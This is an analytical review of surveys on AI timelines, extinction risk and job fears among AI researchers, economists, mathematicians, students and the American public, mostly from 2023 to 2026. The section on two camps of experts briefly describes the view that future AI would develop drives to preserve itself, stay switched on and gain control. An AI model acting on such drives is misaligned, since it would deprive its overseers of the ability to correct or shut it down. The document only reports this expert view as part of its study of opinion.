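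Grace has a good reply to the criticism about who answered. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she explains that her team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, offered payment, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered one question reached the end, so few people can have quit because of the later ones. Women took part less often than men and expected less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Her best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so campaigners can't have produced that figure.

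That evidence does less to answer the criticism of the questions. Someone who can't remember ever thinking about a subject probably has no existing estimate, so she may have made up her 5% on the spot, as Zaller's account of how people answer pollsters would predict. Grace replies that people who had thought a lot about the matter gave similar or slightly higher numbers, which suggests that reflection doesn't make the concern go away. But people who found the idea silly may have stopped thinking about it early on.

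In a 2023 experiment, Karger and colleagues told one group of respondents about some unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The group's answers were nearly a million times lower than usual. Grace objects that, as far as she knows, nobody has repeated the result, and that a person who meant a tiny fraction of a percent would type 0 or 1 percent, not 5. She may be right about AI researchers, who use probabilities at work. But if a question's format can change answers that much, some respondents had no firm belief to report.

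Grace, of AI Impacts, thinks the figures disprove the common assumption that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction. They seem good enough for that purpose, though she doesn't consider them reliable forecasts.

Researchers at University College London (UCL) asked, without mentioning any particular risk, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Only 3.4% concerned existential risk. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%), jobs (7.1%) and hype (5.1%) each came up more often. Long-term fears made up at most 12% of answers, even on a generous count that adds those about alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety and human disempowerment.

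The two sets of results are compatible. The AI Impacts figures show what researchers think is possible when asked, while the UCL figures show how few of them think of it first. A researcher can put the risk of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fake news, which she sees every day. Ruth, the pharmacist, similarly agreed that AI might destroy humanity but never named it as a national problem.

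The UCL survey also has problems. AI Impacts puts its response rate at 4% and says the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. The team also ran the survey in the summer of 2024, before companies released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The survey still found a useful pattern. Respondents who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than others to want fast development and to expect more benefit than risk (Tech Brew, 2025).

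### Two camps among the experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field's survey of 111 experts, suggests why an average can be a poor summary of the field. Field wrote to 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and about 10% replied. Their beliefs tended to cluster around two views. Some respondents saw future AI as a controllable tool that would have no goals of its own and that people could always turn off, and they thought talk of catastrophe was overblown. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives to preserve itself and gain control. Those who held the first view generally wanted AGI sooner.

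The two camps overlap more than this suggests. Although 78% of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risk, 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought existing methods could produce it.

Field also asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well. The paper's abstract gives this as the share who had "heard of" it, which is too low because others knew a little about it. Knowing such concepts was only weakly linked to being concerned. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which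 accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer.

Field thinks some of the scepticism comes from not knowing the research. If so, explaining it should change people's minds. Field randomly gave each participant one of four passages to read, including a summary of the dangers by the prominent AI researcher Stuart Russell, a dramatic near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and an ordinary magazine article about AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the rise could have been due to chance, and the passages had similar effects. Only 87 people remained at that stage, about 22 per passage, so the study could have detected only a large difference. The result counts against the idea that one good article converts experts, but we can infer little from it about the effect of months of reading.

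### The same people, asked twice

The AI Impacts surveys compare one group of researchers with a later one, so they can't show whether particular people changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to follow the same people until 2028. The panel began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. It also includes 60 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the public group had been keen participants in earlier studies. The institute weights the public group's answers to match the national population, but that can't correct for an unusual interest in forecasting.

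LEAP's first report mistakenly said that experts gave a 23% chance to the institute's rapid scenario for AI progress by the end of 2030. In that scenario, AI would write prizewinning novels, outdo any human software engineer and develop cures for cancer by itself. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that respondents had to pick from only three scenarios (slow, moderate and rapid), so choosing one meant only that it fitted better than the other two.

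A bigger problem, discovered later, was that the institute had asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. A panellist who was certain that rapid progress wouldn't happen, but expected 23% of her colleagues to say that it had, would have answered 23%. The institute corrected the report, which now presents the figure as a predicted share of the panel.

LEAP's main measure of social impact is a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Panellists predicted which level AI would reach by 2040, first in summer 2025 and again in the survey's eighth wave, in April and May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the average predictions of people who answered both times.

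| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved most, perhaps because they had more room to move, but no group shifted sharply. Of all participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one, and the rest changed it by one level at most. The experts' most common choice is still level 8. They give a 35% chance to level 9 or 10, the levels that would include transformative AI, up from 32% in the first wave. So the average expert on this panel thinks transformative AI by 2040 is quite possible but doesn't expect it.

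Respondents in the same wave also made forecasts about AGI, defined as an AI system on public sale that can beat nine out of ten professionals, judged by 2025 performance, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation and cost at most five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

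The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, but people who quote it often leave that out. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, then its overall chance of arriving by 2050 is 40%. By the same calculation, the overall chance passes 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because they combine the medians of different people's answers. Respondents were also predicting when a majority of experts would agree that AGI exists, which might be a while after it does.

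These forecasts are far more cautious than the ones the public hears most often. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Someone who assumes the heads of AI companies speak for experts in general will think experts expect AGI decades sooner than most of them do.

The panel holds a middle position, but on short-range questions it has tended to underestimate how fast AI would improve. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. One reader pointed out that this meant five problems out of 15, and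 that earlier models had solved three between them. But the institute had found the same tendency on three other benchmarks. The experts did better in spring 2026, though still not well. They expected that by the end of the year the best model would be able to do software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

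The public group expects less from AI than the experts do. In the first three waves, it predicted less progress than the experts on 71% of the forecasts and more on 21%. In spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, while the median member of the public expected this by 2037. The public is also less likely to expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years (42%, compared with 57.5% of experts).

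If the public learns from experts after a delay, it should eventually start to catch up. Over these nine months it fell further behind, as the gap between the two averages on Silver's scale grew from 0.68 to 0.81. The public's average moved 0.07 towards the experts' current average, and at that pace it would take almost nine years to get there. Nine months is too short a period for a reliable estimate, and a change of 0.07 may be noise. But if the experts' change of mind is going to spread to the public, it had barely started to by the spring of 2026.

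### What changed researchers' minds

The largest recorded shift in researchers' forecasts was 13 years, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. It has two obvious explanations. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many leading AI scientists signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023. Both happened between the two surveys, so the timing alone can't show which of them mattered.

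The other answers help to separate the influence of the signatories from that of the product. The signatories were warning about extinction, so if they had persuaded their colleagues, the extinction estimates should have risen. Those stayed at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The predicted dates did move, and a surprisingly capable product gives people a direct reason to revise those. This suggests that what AI could do mattered more than what eminent people said about it, although the median tends to stay at round numbers, which could hide a modest rise in concern.

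The flat extinction figures also fit Kuran's account of hidden opinions, in which anonymous answers can stay the same while public statements change. The median was already 5% in 2016, when few well-known AI researchers talked about the subject in public. The statement may have made it easier to voice a worry that many had already reported anonymously. For the forecast dates, however, the anonymous answers themselves changed.

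There is much less evidence on the effect of arguments. In Field's reading test, the readings had almost no effect, but they were short and the groups were small. No comparable study has followed researchers through a longer course of reading or debate.

None of these surveys asked researchers which colleagues they had talked to or whose opinions they trusted. On Silver's scale, the gap between LEAP's experts and its superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 in nine months. The superforecasters may have been following the experts, whose forecasts the institute publishes, or both groups may have been watching the same new models. LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists also gave similar forecasts from the start. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between these groups showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than chance would produce. If belief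 had been spreading slowly from the people who build AI to everyone else who studies it, the builders should have started out clearly more convinced than the others.

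## Surveys of other academics and of students

Surveys that compare AI specialists, other academics, students and the general public rarely show the order that would be expected if belief passed from each group to the next. In that case, economists would be a little less convinced than AI specialists, students less convinced than their professors, and the general public least convinced of all.

### Economists

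Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
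- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all five-day programming jobs, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and can do years of research in months or days.

On average, economists gave these scenarios chances of 39%, 47% and 14%, and the public gave them 41%, 41% and 18%. The public's higher figure for rapid progress may not reflect stronger belief, since someone with no idea which scenario is most likely would probably give each a chance of about a third.

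Respondents then forecast the US economy, first based on everything they expected and then assuming rapid AI progress. The table gives the median forecasts for annual growth in 2045–49 and for the share of adults working or looking for work in 2050. In 2025, growth was about 2.4% and the share was about 62.6%.

| Group | Growth | Growth if AI progress is rapid | In the labour force | In the labour force if AI progress is rapid |
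|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI specialists | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The typical economist expects AI to become very capable but not to transform the economy. Even if machines surpassed people at most tasks by 2030, she would expect growth two decades later to be slower than the 4.06% a year that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. She would expect a bigger effect on work, with AI eliminating about 10 million jobs by 2050. To explain why growth would be modest, economists most often said that electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity.

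In the usual account of the chain, economists' views should fall between those of AI specialists and the public. On growth, the public falls between the other two groups instead. On employment, the public expects the smallest effect from rapid progress, which fits that account. But the differences between groups are small compared with the differences within them.

Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. Suppose, for example, that two economists both expect growth of 3.5% if progress is rapid and 2.5% otherwise, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 30%. Their overall forecasts are 2.6% and 2.8%. Now suppose both give rapid progress a 14% chance, but one expects it to bring growth of 3% and the other 8%. Their forecasts are about 2.6% and 3.3%, a much wider gap.

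This fits Fisher and Severini's view that people who disagree about transformative AI disagree more about history than about computers. It also suggests that new AI products may change economists' minds less than AI researchers'. An impressive model is good evidence of how fast AI is improving, but weaker evidence of how long companies will take to reorganise around it.

The economists who answered may not be typical. Karger and colleagues wrote to 4,866 experts of all kinds, and about 3% completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, though adjusting for this made little difference. Only two came from the group of well-known economists, so the survey provides almost no evidence about the people whose endorsement would be most influential.

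Support for government action was a poor indicator of belief in transformative AI. Only 14% of economists favoured a job guarantee. The public supported both a job guarantee and a universal basic income, even though it expected a smaller fall in the workforce than economists did.

### Mathematicians' own accounts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released AI-written papers on hundreds of open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) called the day one of the biggest in mathematical history. The papers included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She had always thought the conjecture was true, but she described the AI's method as "alien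 craziness".

Amazement suggests that something came sooner than expected, but doesn't show how much sooner. A few mathematicians were more specific in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of signed comments. Xiaolei Wu had expected such a day about a year later than it came. Tim Santens had considered one of the results, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, "complete science fiction".

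The Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, was resolved in November. A month earlier, the Fields medallist Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would prove it together around 2050, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). Tao had not been habitually sceptical of AI, and The Decoder credits him with correctly predicting in 2023 that it could be a reliable co-author of mathematical research by 2026.

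Many mathematicians had begun to change their minds before October. In August, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026), an essay on the blog Schneier on Security, still called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". That summer the mathematician Daniel Litt described a future in which AI left little reason to employ human mathematicians. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he thought this unlikely but said the profession urgently needed to adapt. On 5 October, the day before the release, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) wrote in *Mathematics of the Future* that mathematics could no longer be practised the old way even if AI progress stopped immediately.

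Seeing AI solve problems they knew well seems to have moved people most. In August, Yuen (2026) wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that earlier AI results had impressed him, but that the latest batch affected him personally because it included a problem he had spent years on as a graduate student. In October, Roman Sauer was stunned to find one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems.

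This supports the view that people react directly to what AI does. Mathematicians knew the problems in their own fields were hard without a famous colleague telling them. Many of the proofs also came in a form that a computer can check, so mathematicians could accept a result before anyone understood it. Economists can't check a claim about growth in 2050 that way. Mathematicians may therefore have been unusually quick to accept that AI can do research mathematics, which is a narrower claim than that AI will transform society.

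Signed comments are limited evidence because the people with the strongest feelings are the most likely to write, and they may say what they think colleagues want to hear. Hagen (2026) later invited mathematicians to answer a set list of questions in *Informal questionnaire for researchers*, but he made the answers public and said it would not be a rigorous survey. Nobody seems to have asked a sample of mathematicians the same question before and after October, so it is unknown how much their expectations changed.

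### A survey of young mathematicians

Three graduate students at MIT did run an anonymous survey, which they published on 29 October. They had meant to question only their own department, but the questionnaire spread to nearly 60 institutions, and 268 graduate students and postdocs answered. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, reports the main results:

| Subject | More pessimistic answer | More optimistic answer |
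|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of staying in academic mathematics | About 70% less likely | 9% more likely |
| Getting a tenured job | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |

The respondents were comparing their prospects with those in mid-July, so the October proofs can't explain all of the change. Unhappy students were also probably more eager than others to pass the questionnaire on. The answers are about careers, not AGI, and a student could expect fewer jobs simply because she thinks universities will spend their money on AI. One respondent compared the $40,000 a year it costs to employ a postdoc with $2,000 worth of AI for a professor.

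Some tenured mathematicians had reassured students that people would still be needed to explain and organise what AI proves. But according to DeepTech, more than half of the survey respondents said they would rather leave than do only that, and some doubted that anyone would pay for it. On this point the students had not adopted the tenured mathematicians' outlook, perhaps because they don't have secure jobs.

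Some researchers acted on their beliefs quickly. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed out a major result of their own after hearing a rumour that AI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture. Hurrying out a paper is risky, so they must have taken the rumour seriously. Just over two weeks after the release, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard and urged departments to change how they hire and judge researchers, according to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026). A similar meeting on doctoral training had already taken place in September.

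### Harvard undergraduates and American voters

According to the one-sentence May 2023 statement on AI extinction risk, reducing that risk should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the statement in July 2023. When the Harvard Undergraduate Association surveyed 273 students in 2024, only about 40% agreed with it.

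This result is hard to explain with the simple chain. Harvard students meet researchers and other academics every week, and they had an extra year to absorb the warning, yet they were 30 points less likely than voters to endorse it. Chance can't easily explain the gap, because random samples of these sizes would have margins of error of about six points for the students and three for the voters.

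But the students surveyed may not have been a random sample of Harvard students, who are themselves unrepresentative of students in general. People who came to a Harvard talk on the subject in 2026 were far more receptive, with 93% agreeing before it began. Voters may also have been more willing to agree with a serious-sounding statement they had never thought about, and students quicker to object to its comparison with nuclear war.

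The result could even fit a chain in which doubt spreads from professors to students, if most of the students' professors thought the warning exaggerated. Testing this would require asking professors and students at many universities, as well as the public, the same question in the same month.

### Americans under 30

National polls of young people show a rapid rise in worry about AI, mostly about jobs. *Young Adults' AI Job Anxiety Peaks, June 2026 Pew Survey* (Cross, 2026) reports that 73% of Americans under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. For the first time, a majority of them (55%) were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

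The share expecting fewer jobs rose more steeply among young adults than in any other age group, which brought them roughly level with people aged 30 to 64. If students had been passing the belief on to the public, young adults should have been ahead.

Few young people can have learned to worry about AI from losing a job to it themselves. In a poll of 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34, 3% said they had lost a job to AI and 24% said they knew someone affected (Talev, 2026, *Youth poll*). *The kids are right about AI* (Abrams, 2026) notes that young people also use AI the most, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain their worry either.

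Their concern may partly reflect a wider pessimism. The autumn 2026 Harvard Youth Poll of 2,024 people aged 18 to 29 found mounting economic anxiety and record-low optimism about the country's future (The Harvard Crimson, *Democratic Youth Vote Dominates Midterm Predictions, Harvard Poll Finds*, 2026). Only 9% thought the country was heading in the right direction (Peck and Talev, *Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump*, 2026). People that pessimistic might expect fewer jobs whatever they thought of AI. The poll ended on 7 October, the day after OpenAI's release, too early to show any effect of the proofs.

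People who expect fewer jobs can also disagree widely about how powerful AI will become. Someone who expects chatbots to replace some call-centre staff would give Pew the same answer as someone who expects machines to replace everyone.

### Falling enrolment in computing

Students' choice of degree might reveal more about their beliefs than their survey answers do, because a degree takes years and a lot of money. In autumn 2026, undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12%, while total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. Business Standard reported these National Student Clearinghouse figures in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (October 2026).

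Some students may have avoided computing because they expect AI to do most programming by the time they graduate. But belief in powerful AI could just as well attract students who want to help build it, so the drop can't measure how many students hold that belief.

A poor job market would be enough to explain students' choices, since a student could hear that recent graduates were struggling and choose another subject without having any opinion about AI in 2035. Karger and colleagues cite a US study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to others. But AI may not have caused the weak job market. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark that was not linked to whether firms had adopted AI.

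Enrolment in other subjects would help distinguish between the explanations. Students who expect AI to take over most desk work should also be avoiding accounting and law. If they are worried only about programming jobs, those subjects should be gaining some of the students that computing has lost.

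## Surveys of the general public

About half of Americans think AI will eventually surpass people, and almost as many say they worry that it will end the human race, but very few name it among the country's main problems. Different polls can therefore make the public look convinced or indifferent. Changes over time are harder to establish because pollsters must repeat a question in the same words to measure a trend. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), last updated in January 2024, lists 45 high-quality American surveys, but most surveys on the subject cover only a single moment, as Our World in Data points out.

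### Hearing of it and thinking it possible

By early 2026, 78% of Americans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). But they may not have heard the claim that machines might soon outdo people at everything, since most news about AI concerns chatbots, jobs or deepfakes.

When a pollster suggests that AI will become more intelligent than people, a majority agrees. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans around the start of April how likely this was to happen eventually. A tenth said it already had, and another 44% thought it likely. But in an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo, 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence" (Android Central, 2025). If opinion didn't change between the polls, at least 15% of Americans would have agreed with both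 statements. People who have never considered a subject often agree with whatever the pollster suggests.

Americans sound more convinced that advanced AI will be developed when a pollster describes it first. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults. The survey described "expert-level AI" as performing as well as skilled experts across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman AI" as significantly exceeding the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks. Among respondents, 75% thought someone would develop expert-level AI, and 67% thought someone would develop superhuman AI.

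The Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems, sponsored the survey and used it to make its case in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The survey's descriptions named large companies that were working on such systems, which may have made success seem more likely. They also mentioned that many AI researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or weeks. Few respondents expected the step to be quick, so this opinion can't have persuaded many of them. Finding out whether it persuaded any would require a comparison group that didn't read it.

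Long before ChatGPT, many people thought AI might threaten humanity. AI Impacts' *The public supports regulating AI for safety* cites Monmouth University polls in which 44% of Americans saw AI as a possible existential threat in 2015, and 55% in 2023. Few well-known AI researchers were warning about this in public in 2015, so the 44% had probably got the idea from films, celebrities or their own reasoning.

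### How the question changes the answer

Poll figures for fear of extinction or catastrophe from AI range from 9% to 83%. At the low end, Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked about 1,450 British adults in 2024 to write down the three likeliest causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any. YouGov (2025) had Americans choose up to three causes from a list of eleven. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll that asked 3,008 American voters directly about extinction caused by AI. At the high end, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* (2023) reports a poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, that asked whether AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe.

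| What people had to do | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Name AI, unprompted, as a likely cause of extinction | British adults, 2024 | 9% |
| Pick AI from a list of causes | US adults, 2025 | 16% |
| Call extinction because of AI likely | US voters, 2026 | 27% |
| Say they are concerned that AI will end the human race | US adults, April 2026 | 45% |
| Agree that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event | US voters, 2023 | 83% |

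The 83% is the least informative of these figures, because a catastrophic event doesn't have to kill everyone, and people can agree that something "could" happen while thinking it very unlikely.

The effect of prompting is clearest in the British results. About 17% of people picked AI from a YouGov list in 2023, nearly twice the share who named it without a list a year later. Climate change, by contrast, got 58% without a list and only 38% with one, probably because people who had a list chose fewer items. Rethink Priorities suggests that AI may not occur to people until somebody mentions it, or that they think of it but are afraid of looking silly. The second explanation would make this a small case of people hiding an opinion that others share, though it is hard to see why anyone would feel embarrassed on an anonymous online form.

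Few comparable figures exist for other countries. The Existential Risk Observatory also asked people to name likely causes of extinction without suggesting any, and about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI. The British are therefore not unusual, but nearly all the evidence on trends comes from the United States.

Question order seems to matter much less than prompting. In April 2023 YouGov asked about extinction by AI straight after a question that quoted fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". People complained that this was leading. YouGov then ran a second poll that dropped the lead-in, let respondents say that extinction by AI was impossible, and asked about eight other threats. In both polls, 46% were concerned about extinction by AI. In the second, AI ranked fifth of the nine threats, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%)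 and climate change (52%).

The second poll also found that only 43% of respondents were concerned about human extinction from any cause, fewer than were concerned about extinction from AI alone. Anyone worried about extinction from AI should also be worried about extinction in general, so naming a cause must create some of the worry.

### When the public expects it

In 2018 the public seemed to expect advanced AI much sooner than experts did. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how likely it was that machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. According to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the individual forecasts using the method Grace's team had used for AI researchers, they got a 50% chance by 2026 for the public,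 compared with 2061 for the researchers. Separately, Toby Walsh found median forecasts of 2061 for AI experts and 2039 for readers of a news article about AI.

In 2018 the public expected advanced AI sooner than most AI researchers did. By 2026 this appeared to have reversed, since the public members of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, expected slower progress and smaller effects than its experts did. Both results are hard to explain if belief passes from experts to the public. People can't have learned their early dates in 2018 from AI researchers, who mostly didn't hold them, and a reversal would mean that the public has since become less convinced as experts became more so.

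However, the researchers were asked about machines that beat all humans at all tasks, while the public was asked only about machines that beat the median human. Zhang and Dafoe doubt that this explains a gap of 35 years, and they say that a 2017 pilot survey with the researchers' definition gave similar results. But the pilot question they print is about computers with the intelligence of "an average human being", which is also an easier standard than the researchers' one. The difference in definitions could therefore explain a good part of the gap.

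The dates may also come from the periods Zhang and Dafoe asked about, which were the next 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone with no idea might say "about 50%" for the first period and give higher numbers for the longer ones, and the median answers look much like that. If the shortest period had been 30 years, the same person might have said 50% for that instead. Respondents with degrees in computer science or engineering were a little more cautious, at 50% by 2028 and 73% by 2068.

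The Sentience Institute's AIMS surveys put the same questions to national samples in late 2021 and spring 2023 (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*). In 2023 the median forecast was that sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences, would arrive in five years. Forecasts were significantly shorter than in 2021, and one person in five thought some AI was already sentient. Sentience is not the same as ability, but there is no sign in these answers that the public was becoming more sceptical.

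People respond very differently to questions about particular kinds of work. In its April 2026 poll, YouGov asked how AI compared with professionals at 22 abilities, and how it would compare in ten years. The table gives the share who said "somewhat better" or "much better" for some of these abilities.

| Ability | Better now | Better in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
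| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Performing surgery | 14% | 21% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |

Respondents expected ten years of progress to make surprisingly little difference. Diagnosis had the largest increase of the 22 abilities, and no majority expected AI to be better than professionals at any of them by 2036. Yet in the same poll, 54% thought AI already was, or was likely to become, more intelligent than people.

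Members of the public other than LEAP's unusually keen volunteers also expect slow progress. The form of the question probably explains much of the reversal, since people give early dates for machine intelligence in general but doubt that a machine will soon outperform a surgeon. Comparing AI with professionals also sets a higher standard than comparing it with the median human, because the median human can't perform surgery.

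The experts' side of the reversal is much better established, because AI Impacts has asked experts its question more than once. To find out whether the public's views have also changed, someone would have to ask a new national sample Zhang and Dafoe's question.

### Concern since 2021

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the percentages who were more concerned than excited:

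| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) shows that the 2021 question began with a short explanation of AI, which Pew later dropped. The 2022 result was almost identical to the 2021 result, so dropping it probably made little difference.

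Concern about AI rose by 14 points between December 2022 and early August 2023. Over the next three years it didn't rise among adults as a whole, even though AI improved greatly. If people were reacting only to what AI could do, their concern should have kept rising.

Overall concern has stayed flat since 2023, but it has risen by 13 points among people under 30 and fallen by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. Whatever is raising concern among the younger group is evidently not spreading to the older one.

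Worry about extinction has fluctuated more. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) found that 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The share fell to 43% that November, in a smaller poll by YouGov (2023), and to 36% by the end of 2024, according to the trade site MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) reported 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June, and the share had reached 45% by April 2026. YouGov draws its samples from a panel of volunteers, but it did so throughout, so this shouldn't have affected the trend much.

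Responses to a vaguer question show a similar dip. In an annual survey for Bentley University, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

Such a dip fits either Zaller's account or a Bass model in which believers can stop believing. It is further evidence against the view that the public reacts directly to AI's abilities, since AI improved throughout 2024 while worry about it was low.

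Worry about extinction recovered by eight points between March 2025 and April 2026 without a rise in general unease about AI. The share of Americans who described themselves as "concerned" about advances in AI was 47% when YouGov (2025) asked in March 2025, and still 47% in April 2026. People who were already uneasy may have begun to take extinction more seriously.

Opinions about AI's overall impact seem fairly settled. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys, in the spring and summer of 2026, with 1,241 people taking part in both. In the first, 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over ten years, and in the second 39% did, a difference small enough to be chance. The correlation between each person's two answers was 0.64, almost the same as for how often they used AI (0.66). If people were making up their answers on the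 spot, the correlation would be much lower. They may still make up answers about superintelligence, which they have thought about less.

The belief that AI will reduce the number of jobs is more widespread and has grown faster. Pew found that 64% of Americans expected this in 2024 and 71% in 2026. In Gallup's polls, the share rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026, and in Quinnipiac University (2026) it rose from 56% to 70% in less than a year.

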